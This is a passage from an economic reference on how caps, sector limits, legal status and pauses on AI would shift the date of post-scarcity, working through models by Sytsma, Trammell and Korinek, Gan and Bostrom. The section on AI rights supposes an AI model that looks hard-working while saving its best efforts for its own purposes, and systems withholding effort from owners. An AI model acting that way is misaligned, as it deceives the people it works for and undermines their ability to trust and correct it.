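The most detailed published estimate of what a permanent limit would cost comes from the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two extreme economies. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and they can multiply. Production in the two worlds follows

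Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

K is ordinary capital, and ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Agents and people are perfect substitutes. Research effort also differs:

Tool World: research effort = (1 + tool boost) × human researchers

Agent World: research effort = human researchers + ψ × agent researchers

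The tool boost is between 0.1 and 0.9, and ψ, the number of human researchers that one agent can replace, is between 1 and 20. In both worlds, human researchers start at 0.5% of the workforce, and that share grows 1.8% a year.

The supply of agents depends on computing hardware:

agents = χ × computing hardware

Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on this hardware, and its price falls 15% a year until it reaches 1% of the 2025 level. From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as computing gets cheaper, which represents agents building more agents.

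New ideas come from a semi-endogenous equation:

yearly increase in A = constant × research effort × A^φ

Sytsma sets φ to 0.45 but describes its effect inconsistently. The equation as written implies a β of 0.55, while other readings of the text give 0.45 or 1.45. All three are well below the worked example's value of 3, and a lower β makes agents more valuable. A tenfold rise in research labour eventually multiplies A by 2.2 when β is 3, and by at least 4.9 when β is 1.45 or lower.

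Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from their ranges. GDP grew 2.0% a year on average in Tool World, compared with 1.8% in a version without AI. In Agent World it grew 5.8% a year on average, with a median of 4.6%. The gap in annual growth between the two worlds averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6.

By 2045, GDP in Agent World was about 3.6 times larger on average. A few extreme runs raised this average a lot, and some of them ended with GDP several orders of magnitude higher. The median gap of 2.6 points compounds over 20 years to a factor of only about 1.7.

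Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 points a year, when computing power was scarce and agents were inefficient. The equations suggest this is because human researchers get the tool boost in Tool World but not in Agent World, so an economy with very few agents does less research than one with good tools. A real economy that allowed agents could keep the tools as well.

### Which assumptions drive the gap

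Sytsma tested which parameters best predict the gap by shuffling the values of each in turn and measuring how much worse the predictions became. The most important was χ, the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run. The share of GDP spent on computing and the research ability of each agent also mattered a great deal.

χ is one of the parameters with the least evidence behind it. Sytsma bases it on the amount of computation a human brain does, and calculates that a brain-level agent would need 2 × 10^19 operations per working day. That is about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day (10^15 operations a second for one day). But even the most favourable value of χ in the simulations requires 100 petaFLOP-days per agent. Taken at face value, the range implies that agents are at least 400 times less efficient than the brain. If AI software came close to the brain's efficiency, the gap could be much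 larger than the simulations show.

How fast research gets harder also matters. Sytsma lets φ change by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research, because they might get in each other's way or organise themselves better than people do. Nobody has data on this effect, but a change of 0.01 in φ moves the growth gap by nearly one point in the middle of the range and by up to three points near the ends.

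When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they make up more than 90%, growth is much faster by 2045, although Sytsma gives the difference in different places as more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points. In those runs, technological growth first slows because ideas get harder to find, then recovers after about 2042, when there are enough agents to outweigh this effect. The results suggest that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

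Part of this jump comes from measuring agents as a share. If one agent does the work of one human researcher, M is 1.3 at a share of 25%, 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Moving from 50% to 90% therefore adds eight times as much research labour as moving from zero to 50%. The share is also a result of the simulation, not something a government sets. The runs that pass 90% have cheap agents and plenty of computing power, which also raise production. Where agents are expensive, relaxing a limit from 50% to 90% might change very little.

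Sytsma also estimates the value of bringing the takeoff year forward by one year. With future output discounted at 8% a year, the median estimate is about 60% of a year's GDP, with a 5th percentile of 20% and a 95th percentile of 380%. These figures are probably too high, because the method moves everything after takeoff one year earlier, including growth that would have happened anyway. For an economy that grows 2% a year with no acceleration, the same formula gives about 20% of a year's GDP if the takeoff year is 2028, so ordinary growth could account for about a third of the median.

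### How much follows from the definition of Tool World

Sytsma calls it unsurprising that Agent World grows faster, since the model defines Tool World as an economy in which the human population limits growth. This definition is stricter than the word "tool" suggests.

The tool boost to research is constant within a run, so M is fixed at a value between 1.1 and 1.9 for all twenty years. Tool World is therefore a slightly tighter version of the cap at 2. In the worked example, a boost of that size puts the threshold between 104 and 114 years away, compared with 115 without AI. Real tools improve, and if their boost to researchers grew every year, the growth rate of S would also rise every year.

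Tools have no direct effect on production in Tool World. A program that helped an accountant finish twice as many tax returns would add nothing to output unless it also helped somebody make a discovery. This omission is large enough to change the result. If tools made the average worker 50% more productive by 2045 and capital kept pace, Tool World would grow about two percentage points faster each year, enough to close more than three quarters of the median gap.

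Agent World has the opposite bias. Agents count as additional workers, so they raise output even if they discover nothing. By 2045, agents doing two thirds as much work as the human workforce would be enough to produce the median gap without any extra ideas. The gap is best read as the difference between a pessimistic view of tools and an optimistic view of agents, which is roughly what Sytsma means by calling the two worlds boundary scenarios.

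The growth rates are for total GDP, but the threshold is ten times today's output per person, so converting the results into dates requires first subtracting population growth of about 0.6% a year.

| Path | GDP growth | Growth per person | Years to ten times today's output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 1.4% | 167 |
| Agent World, median | 4.6% | 4.0% | 59 |
| Agent World, mean | 5.8% | 5.2% | 46 |

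Without the correction for population, the times to post-scarcity would be 116, 51 and 41 years. The error is far larger for Tool World because population growth makes up nearly a third of its total growth.

These dates come from extrapolating twenty years of simulated growth far beyond the period the model was built to cover. For Agent World, they are probably too late, because growth is still accelerating in many runs when the simulation ends. In the median case, output per person in 2045 is 2.2 times its 2025 level. Reaching the threshold would take another 39 years at the same average growth rate, but only 16 if growth rose to 10% a year. Slower population growth would delay Tool World's date, while better tools would bring it forward.

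### A limit by sector

The RAND simulations let agents into research and production together, so they cannot show what would happen if the law allowed only one. Trammell and Korinek treat the two separately. For production, their simplest case makes machines perfect substitutes for workers:

output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is how much a machine produces each year relative to its own cost, and B is the productivity of a worker. Machines can build more machines, and their number grows at

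growth of machines = share of output invested × A − depreciation

Suppose a machine produces output worth half its cost each year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of machines wear out annually. Once machines do nearly all the work, output grows 7.5% a year and rises tenfold in 31 years, even if research stops. If A also rises because people are still doing research, growth speeds up.

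Scarce land and materials would slow this process, but only slightly at first. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5%. If the share stayed at 5%, automating production would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

When machines may do research but not production, people are still needed to make things, including the computers that AI researchers run on. The number of machines available for research can therefore grow only as fast as output. In the worked example, each 1% rise in productivity allows 1% more research labour but comes with research getting 3% harder, so growth fades unless the population grows. The initial jump in research labour is then the main influence on when post-scarcity arrives.

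The next table compares the possible limits, assuming a constant population and the production figures above. The columns give the size of the initial jump in research labour in cases where machines are allowed to do research.

| What machines may do | Years to the threshold, no initial jump | Tenfold jump | Hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16,650 | – | – |
| Research only | 2,475 | 248 | 25 |
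| Production only | 21 | – | – |
| Both | 18 | 9 | 4 |

(The dates for production count from a year in which machines already do nearly all the work at today's level of output. The wait until then comes on top.)

A ban on automated research delays post-scarcity by three years if there is no initial jump and by 17 if the jump is a hundredfold. A ban on automated production delays it by more than two thousand years without the jump and by 21 with it. The delay therefore depends most on the assumed size of the jump, and current data allow a wide range. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock has doubled about every ten months, so virtual researchers could outnumber human ones a hundred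 to one in five and a half years if the trend continued and every chip did research. In practice, most chips will have other uses, and the software may be much less efficient than the brain.

Research might also become less difficult once machines do it, for several reasons that Trammell and Korinek give. More money for human research buys more separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas more money for machine research could buy a single larger system, which might also combine more ideas at once than a person can keep in mind. A laboratory could also run many copies of its best researcher instead of hiring less able ones. Without the decline in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe, λ ÷ β would be about 3/5 instead of 1/3, which would cut the 2,475 years in the table to about 273. For computer chips alone, the ratio is about 5. An economy in which everything improved as readily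 as chips would reach the threshold in 53 years, with growth accelerating throughout.

Other factors could make growth slower. Researchers can learn some of what they need only from the use of new products in the real economy, so even a million brilliant AI researchers might run out of things to learn from. Research may also contain steps that must happen in sequence, or innovators may lose their profits too quickly to justify the investment, as in the second-wave models. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone is more likely than automating production to have a moderate effect on long-run growth, but that it could also have a more explosive one.

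A government that allowed automated research but banned automated production would find the ban difficult to maintain. Better research would soon produce machines capable of the forbidden work, and rising wages would make those machines more profitable every year, since the price of a robot need not rise with the price of labour. A forecast of many decades of growth with only research automated therefore depends on the ban holding despite growing pressure.

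The effect on the date of post-scarcity also depends on which jobs within a sector the law protects. People can keep doing work that is not a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense without holding back everything else. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI as work that people might keep doing even after full automation. Reserving childcare for people would hardly affect the date. Oversight is harder to classify. If a person had to approve every experiment, approval would become a bottleneck, and the number of reviewers would cap M.

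### A limit by law or ownership

Some legal limits on AI exist without any law written specifically for it. AI systems are currently property and cannot own anything, make contracts or refuse work. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this legal status will slow growth once AI systems can do all the work that people do. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of their argument, compares an economy of such systems to serfdom and slavery. It proposes giving AI systems property rights, the right to make contracts, and basic protection against coercion and harm.

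The argument has four parts:

- Workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to work hard.
- They also have little reason to innovate, and their owners may resist new technology. Slaveholders in the American South opposed inventions that would have reduced the demand for slaves.
- Owners keep workers away from the jobs where they would be most useful. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic.
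- Workers who cannot make contracts or be sued are hard to do business with and hard to hold responsible.

The historical evidence is mostly about output. Windfall Trust cites a study by Markevich and Zhuravskaya which found that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total GDP by nearly 18%. It also cites Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. On Soviet farms, the roughly 3% of sown land that stayed in private hands produced 40% to 60% of the country's food.

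The German and Soviet figures are weak evidence about labour rights in particular, because East and West Germany also differed in prices, investment and trade, and private plots grew different things from collective farms. The Russian study is the closest of the three to a test of freedom itself. But none of them measures the rate of innovation, which is needed for the growth equation. At 2% growth, a one-off gain of 18% in GDP brings the threshold forward by about eight years and has no further effect.

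If the German figure applied fully to AI researchers, a lack of rights would halve their useful work. In the worked example, halving S delays the threshold by 11.5 years if research labour grows 6% a year, but by less than three years if it grows 25%. The delay would be much longer if a lack of rights also slowed the growth of research labour. At 15% a year instead of 25%, the threshold would be 52 years away instead of 33. The historical evidence cited gives little indication of which case is more likely.

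Whether any of this applies to AI depends on the systems' goals. In the AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says the argument concerns systems that pursue their own goals coherently over time, and whose goals only partly overlap with those of humans. Such a system might well hold back effort if its owner took everything it produced, but a system with no use for property would work just as well without it.

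AI also differs from human workers in ways that weaken the analogy. A lord could punish a serf but could not retrain him to enjoy the work, whereas a company can keep adjusting a model until it works hard. Windfall Trust replies that coercion works badly, and that monitoring and punishing AI would be harder and more expensive than doing the same to people. This reply is stronger for punishment than for training. The argument would still hold for training if a model learned to look hard-working while saving its best efforts for its own purposes.

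The claim about innovation is less convincing. Employers often own what their human researchers invent, and those researchers still invent. In Romer's theory, the firm that pays for research needs to profit from the result, and a firm that owns its AI researchers can do so. AI companies have also tried hard to automate their own work, unlike the slaveholders who opposed labour-saving machines. Misallocation is a more plausible problem, but copying makes it less severe. One copy of an AI with Einstein's talent can do physics while another answers customers' complaints. The scarce resource is computing power, which already has a market price.

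Rights for AI would also have a drawback, because AI systems would keep part of what the economy produced. Windfall Trust gives the example of AI consuming half of all resources, and argues that faster growth would eventually make up for this. Total output would then have to rise twentyfold for people to have ten times today's output per person, so growth would have to be 30% faster to reach that threshold on the same date, for example 6.5% a year instead of 5%. Taxes on AI wealth, which the post also proposes, would reduce the growth required, but would also reduce the incentive the rights were meant to create.

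Assadi supports similar rights on different assumptions. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes that AI systems should be able to earn wages, hold property and make contracts. He says that Salib and Goldstein, unlike him, imagine AI systems that still want to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres.

Salib and Goldstein's main argument for AI rights, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), is about safety. They warn that AI systems and humans with conflicting goals could end up in catastrophic violence, and argue that the right to own things and to trade would give both sides a reason to cooperate. If they are right, the legal status of AI affects the chance of reaching post-scarcity as well as the date.

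### Comparing a limit with a path that goes safely

The main reason to limit AI is the fear that unrestricted AI might cause a disaster, but estimates of how long a limit would delay post-scarcity often assume that nothing goes wrong without one. In the worked example, a cap at M = 2 appears to cause a delay of 70 years, but the 33-year date for unrestricted AI applies only if there is no disaster. Subtracting one date from the other counts the full delay and leaves out any reduction in the risk of disaster.

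Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World assumes researchers have solved the problem of keeping AI safe and under control, and that the results are meant to cover only the economic side of the decision. Sytsma calculates how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth, without estimating the risk itself. For the period up to 2045, the required value is between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, it would be between 2.4 and 7.7 times. Sytsma describes the first range as a fairly modest requirement when the alternative might be human extinction.

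For the decision-maker who minds risk least, a roughly 10% chance of losing all output from the start would cancel the advantage of Agent World up to 2045. For most of the others, any chance of this would outweigh the advantage, because the formula treats losing all output as infinitely bad. That second result comes from the form of the formula and is a poor guide to policy.

A better comparison includes both the date at which each path reaches post-scarcity and the chance of getting there. If, for illustration, unrestricted AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the economy has a 72% chance of surviving the 33 years to the threshold. If the cap reduces the risk to 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the 104 years is 90%. The cap makes post-scarcity later but more likely, and the choice depends on how much the people deciding care about those who will be alive in the meantime.

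In this example, a cap at M = 2 raises the chance of reaching the threshold only if it cuts the annual risk by more than about two thirds, because the slower path is exposed to danger for three times as long. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, that chance would fall to 35%. Trammell and Korinek also warn that too much caution could increase long-term risk by delaying useful technology.

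## Modelling a pause or delay

Unlike a permanent limit on research labour, a pause ends, and the economy can then make up the research it missed, so a pause of D years may delay post-scarcity by less than D years. In the worked example, a ten-year pause that starts today delays post-scarcity by anything from four days to ten years, depending on whether the pause stops only the use of automated research labour or also its accumulation. Dates without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

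### Stopping use and stopping growth

Suppose potential research labour, meaning all the work that people and machines could do if allowed, starts at today's level and grows at a rate g of 25% a year. Reaching the threshold requires R* = 16,650 research-years, which takes about 33 years without a pause.

A use-only pause forbids research for D years while chips and software keep improving. To find the longest delay this can cause, assume that nobody does any research during the pause, people included. Research then resumes in year D at e^(gD) times today's level, exactly where it would have been anyway. The economy reaches the threshold in the year T that satisfies

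(e^(gT) − e^(gD)) ÷ g = R*

Without the pause, e^(gD) would be 1. Solving for T in both cases and subtracting gives

delay = (1/g) · ln[(g·R* + e^(gD)) ÷ (g·R* + 1)]

For a ten-year pause, the fraction is 4,174.7 ÷ 4,163.5, and the delay is about four days.

A full freeze also stops the chips and software from improving, so potential research labour is still at today's level when the pause ends. If research stops as well, the economy follows its old path exactly D years late. If researchers keep working at today's level, they complete D research-years in the meantime, and

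delay = D − (1/g) · ln[(g·R* + 1) ÷ (g·R* + 1 − g·D)]

For D = 10, this is ten years minus about 21 hours.

### Why the use-only delay is so short

The use-only pause loses about 45 research-years out of 16,650. By year 33, research labour is more than 4,000 times today's level and can do the lost work in four days. Even a pause that lasted all 33 years would delay the threshold by only 2.8 years, the time research labour takes to double.

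The delay is even shorter if people continue their research and only the machines stop. If machine research starts at 1% of human research, as in an earlier example where the threshold was 52 years away, a ten-year ban on using it delays the threshold by about an hour.

Although these delays are tiny, productivity is much lower in the meantime. In year 10, it would be 54% above today's level without the pause, but with research stopped it has not risen at all. The gap shrinks to 2.5% by year 20 only because growth jumps from zero to 24% a year on the day research resumes, compared with 6.6% in an economy that never paused. This assumes that the economy can absorb twelve times as many researchers overnight. If it can't, the delay would be longer than the formula gives.

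### When a use-only pause costs more

The same formula can be written in terms of T₀, the number of years to the threshold without a pause:

delay = (1/g) · ln[1 + (e^(gD) − 1) × e^(−g·T₀)]

The last factor is tiny when research labour must still grow a lot before the threshold, and close to 1 when it need grow only a little. If the threshold were only twice today's output per person, it would be 14 years away, and a ten-year pause would delay it by 15 months. A low β has a similar effect to a low threshold because it reduces the research required. In the section on human researchers, a tenfold rise in output per person required only 227 research-years, given Ekerdt and Wu's corrected β of 0.93 and total factor productivity growth of 1.5% a year. Research labour that grows 25% a year would complete that research in 16 years, and a ten-year pause would delay completion by eight or nine months.

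Pausing later also brings the threshold nearer to the pause. If the pause begins in year s, the lost research is e^(gs) times as large, so the term (e^(gD) − 1) must be multiplied by e^(gs).

| Use-only pause begins in | Delay from a two-year pause | Delay from a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 5.5 hours | 4 days |
| Year 10 | 3 days | 47 days |
| Year 20 | 33 days | 1.3 years |
| Year 30 | 1 year | 7.1 years |

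The formula fails altogether if AI labour grows by being used. In the feedback equation from the section on automated research, for example, the machine workforce grows only when productivity does. If research stops for ten years, the machine workforce also stops growing, and post-scarcity comes ten years late no matter how far away it was. The same applies if AI systems discover the algorithms that improve their successors, or if a company must sell its current AI to pay for future chips.

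### Cases in between

Most real pauses would stop some sources of growth and leave others running. Let h be the rate at which potential research labour grows during the pause, somewhere between zero and g. If no research takes place until the pause ends, and growth then returns to g,

delay = D + (1/g) · ln[(1 + g·R*·e^(−hD)) ÷ (1 + g·R*)]

For a distant threshold, this is very close to

delay ≈ D × (1 − h ÷ g)

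Suppose that more and better chips account for 15 of the 25 percentage points of growth and better software for the other 10. Then h is 15% during a ten-year pause that halts software research but leaves the chip factories running, and the delay is four years. If h were 20%, the delay would be two years.

Choosing h is the hard part because it depends on why people build computing power. In Restrepo's model, computing power grows at a constant rate regardless of output, so h = g. This is more plausible if a ban covers only automated research, because AI companies could still serve paying customers and would still want more chips. A ban on all use of advanced AI would remove much of the income that pays for chips, which would push h towards zero. But h could stay above zero if investors expected the ban to end and kept building.

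### Compute growth in Gan's model

The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the same pause formula for a much nearer endpoint, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It describes a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Because the endpoint is a level of AI capability, not of abundance, none of the delays in the paper is a delay to post-scarcity.

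The model starts when AI has fully automated software engineering. At full speed, the company reaches the endpoint 18 months later, a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

Because compute keeps growing, a company that starts late can repeat its original path with a smaller share of it. Gan calls this the replay identity:

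x₀ · e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

K is total compute, G is its growth rate, x₀ is the usual share of compute for capability research, τ is the length of the delay, and u is the time since the company started. After a year's pause, compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it is as much as half was before the pause.

The company can use the rest to catch up or for something else. If it returns to its usual research share, it moves through the later stages faster than it would have without the pause. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start delays the endpoint by 5.2 months. Gan's formula for this delay is the use-only formula above, with T₀ = 18 months and g equal to the growth rate of research capacity. The delay is a much larger fraction of the pause than in the worked example because the endpoint is so close. The paper also considers an endpoint 36 months away, for which the formula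 gives a delay of about two months.

If the company instead repeats its old path at the old pace, every milestone arrives 12 months late, but most of its compute is free for safety research. In the paper's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. A year's pause near the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, lowers that to 20% if the company then catches up. Spending the year entirely on safety research, and putting all spare compute into safety afterwards, lowers it to 2%. The 75% is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, the 2% becomes 8%.

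Gan also finds that an early pause can reduce risk even when safety research achieves nothing. The company waits while its models are still fairly harmless and then spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points for this reason alone, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This assumes that the danger of each advance does not depend on how fast it happens, and the benefit could disappear if rapid catch-up is itself dangerous.

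### Accumulated compute makes a pause harder to keep

A use-only pause leaves a growing amount of idle capacity that somebody could put to work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this affects an agreement between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of compute growth, it would need only 5.74 months.

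Each side then has less time to discover cheating and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. In the paper's example, the monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The payoffs behind these numbers are assumed, but the direction of the effect follows from the growth of compute.

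In the formula, a ten-year use-only pause therefore causes a delay of only days, mainly because the number of chips keeps growing. That growth would also make the pause hard to enforce, because it shortens the time a rival needs to catch up. The parties could prevent this by limiting the number of chips as well, but that would reduce h and lengthen the delay to years.

### Amodei's "extra year or two"

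In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes slowing AI development. He argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer.

In the worked example, a use-only pause of one to two years starting today would delay post-scarcity by between two and a half and five and a half hours. A full freeze of the same length would delay it by one to two years. Neither quite matches the proposal, since Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A closer version would let AI research labour grow at half its usual rate for four years. AI research labour would then stay two years behind its old path, and post-scarcity would come two years late.

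The full delay also better fits the proposal's purpose, which is to make dangerous capabilities arrive later. A company that caught up quickly after a pause would undo part of that. Based on Gan's numbers, delaying the endpoint by 12 months would take a pause of about 23 months if the company then returned to its usual research share, and delaying it by 24 months would take a pause of about 39. So if the plan works as intended, one or two years is a sensible estimate of the delay to post-scarcity. It is probably an upper estimate, because later growth in computing power could make up some of the lost time.

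Amodei's November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), complicates the calculation. It calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), this could mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

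The six-week delay happens once, so it can hardly move the date by more than six weeks. But a waiting period for every new model lowers the growth rate for as long as the rule lasts. Suppose a new generation would otherwise arrive every six months, and each wait adds two to three months. If all growth in AI research labour came from these generations, that growth would fall from 25% a year to between 17% and 19%, and the threshold would be 43 to 48 years away instead of 33. If half the growth came from chips, which the rule does not affect, the threshold would be 37 to 39 years away. Both ranges are probably too pessimistic, because they are calculated as if the rule stays in force until post-scarcity and nobody makes progress on the next model during the wait, when people and older models could keep working on it.

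### Where to place a pause, and whether it is worth it

The formula for the post-scarcity date does not include risk, so it cannot determine whether a delay is worthwhile. A ten-year pause might achieve nothing, so it is not justified just because it delays post-scarcity by only four days. A pause that prevents a catastrophe could be worthwhile even if it delays post-scarcity by ten years. Weighing the delay against the reduction in risk requires a model of how risk falls over time.

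*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting for safer AI means more people die before it can help them. In the simplest version of the model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

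If safety improves over time, waiting can be worthwhile. The best wait is longest when progress is fairly slow. When progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

The best time to pause depends on when safety research is most productive. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI is ready to deploy, then a burst lasting weeks to months because researchers can study the real system. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year before slowing. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists but before it is fully deployed. In some, it is better to develop AGI faster so that this productive period starts sooner.

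Amodei reasons similarly about a 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he did not sign the letter, and he now says that a pause made little sense then because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones.

Gan's results support a late pause only under narrower conditions. If safety research is equally productive throughout, a 12-month pause works best at the start. The best date moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive by the endpoint and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. Even then, waiting until the best date instead of pausing at once lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Bostrom's case for waiting is stronger because it assumes a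 sudden burst of progress, which is a guess about systems that nobody has yet been able to study.

A late pause also delays post-scarcity by longer than an early one if it stops only the use of AI labour, as the table of starting years shows. In a full freeze, the starting year doesn't affect the date of post-scarcity, so it can be chosen for safety alone.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and then produce a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ends. This is the use-only case, considered for its effect on safety. Counting only people alive today favours short waits, but Bostrom notes that when his earlier work also counted people who might live in the future, it found that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes human extinction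 less likely.
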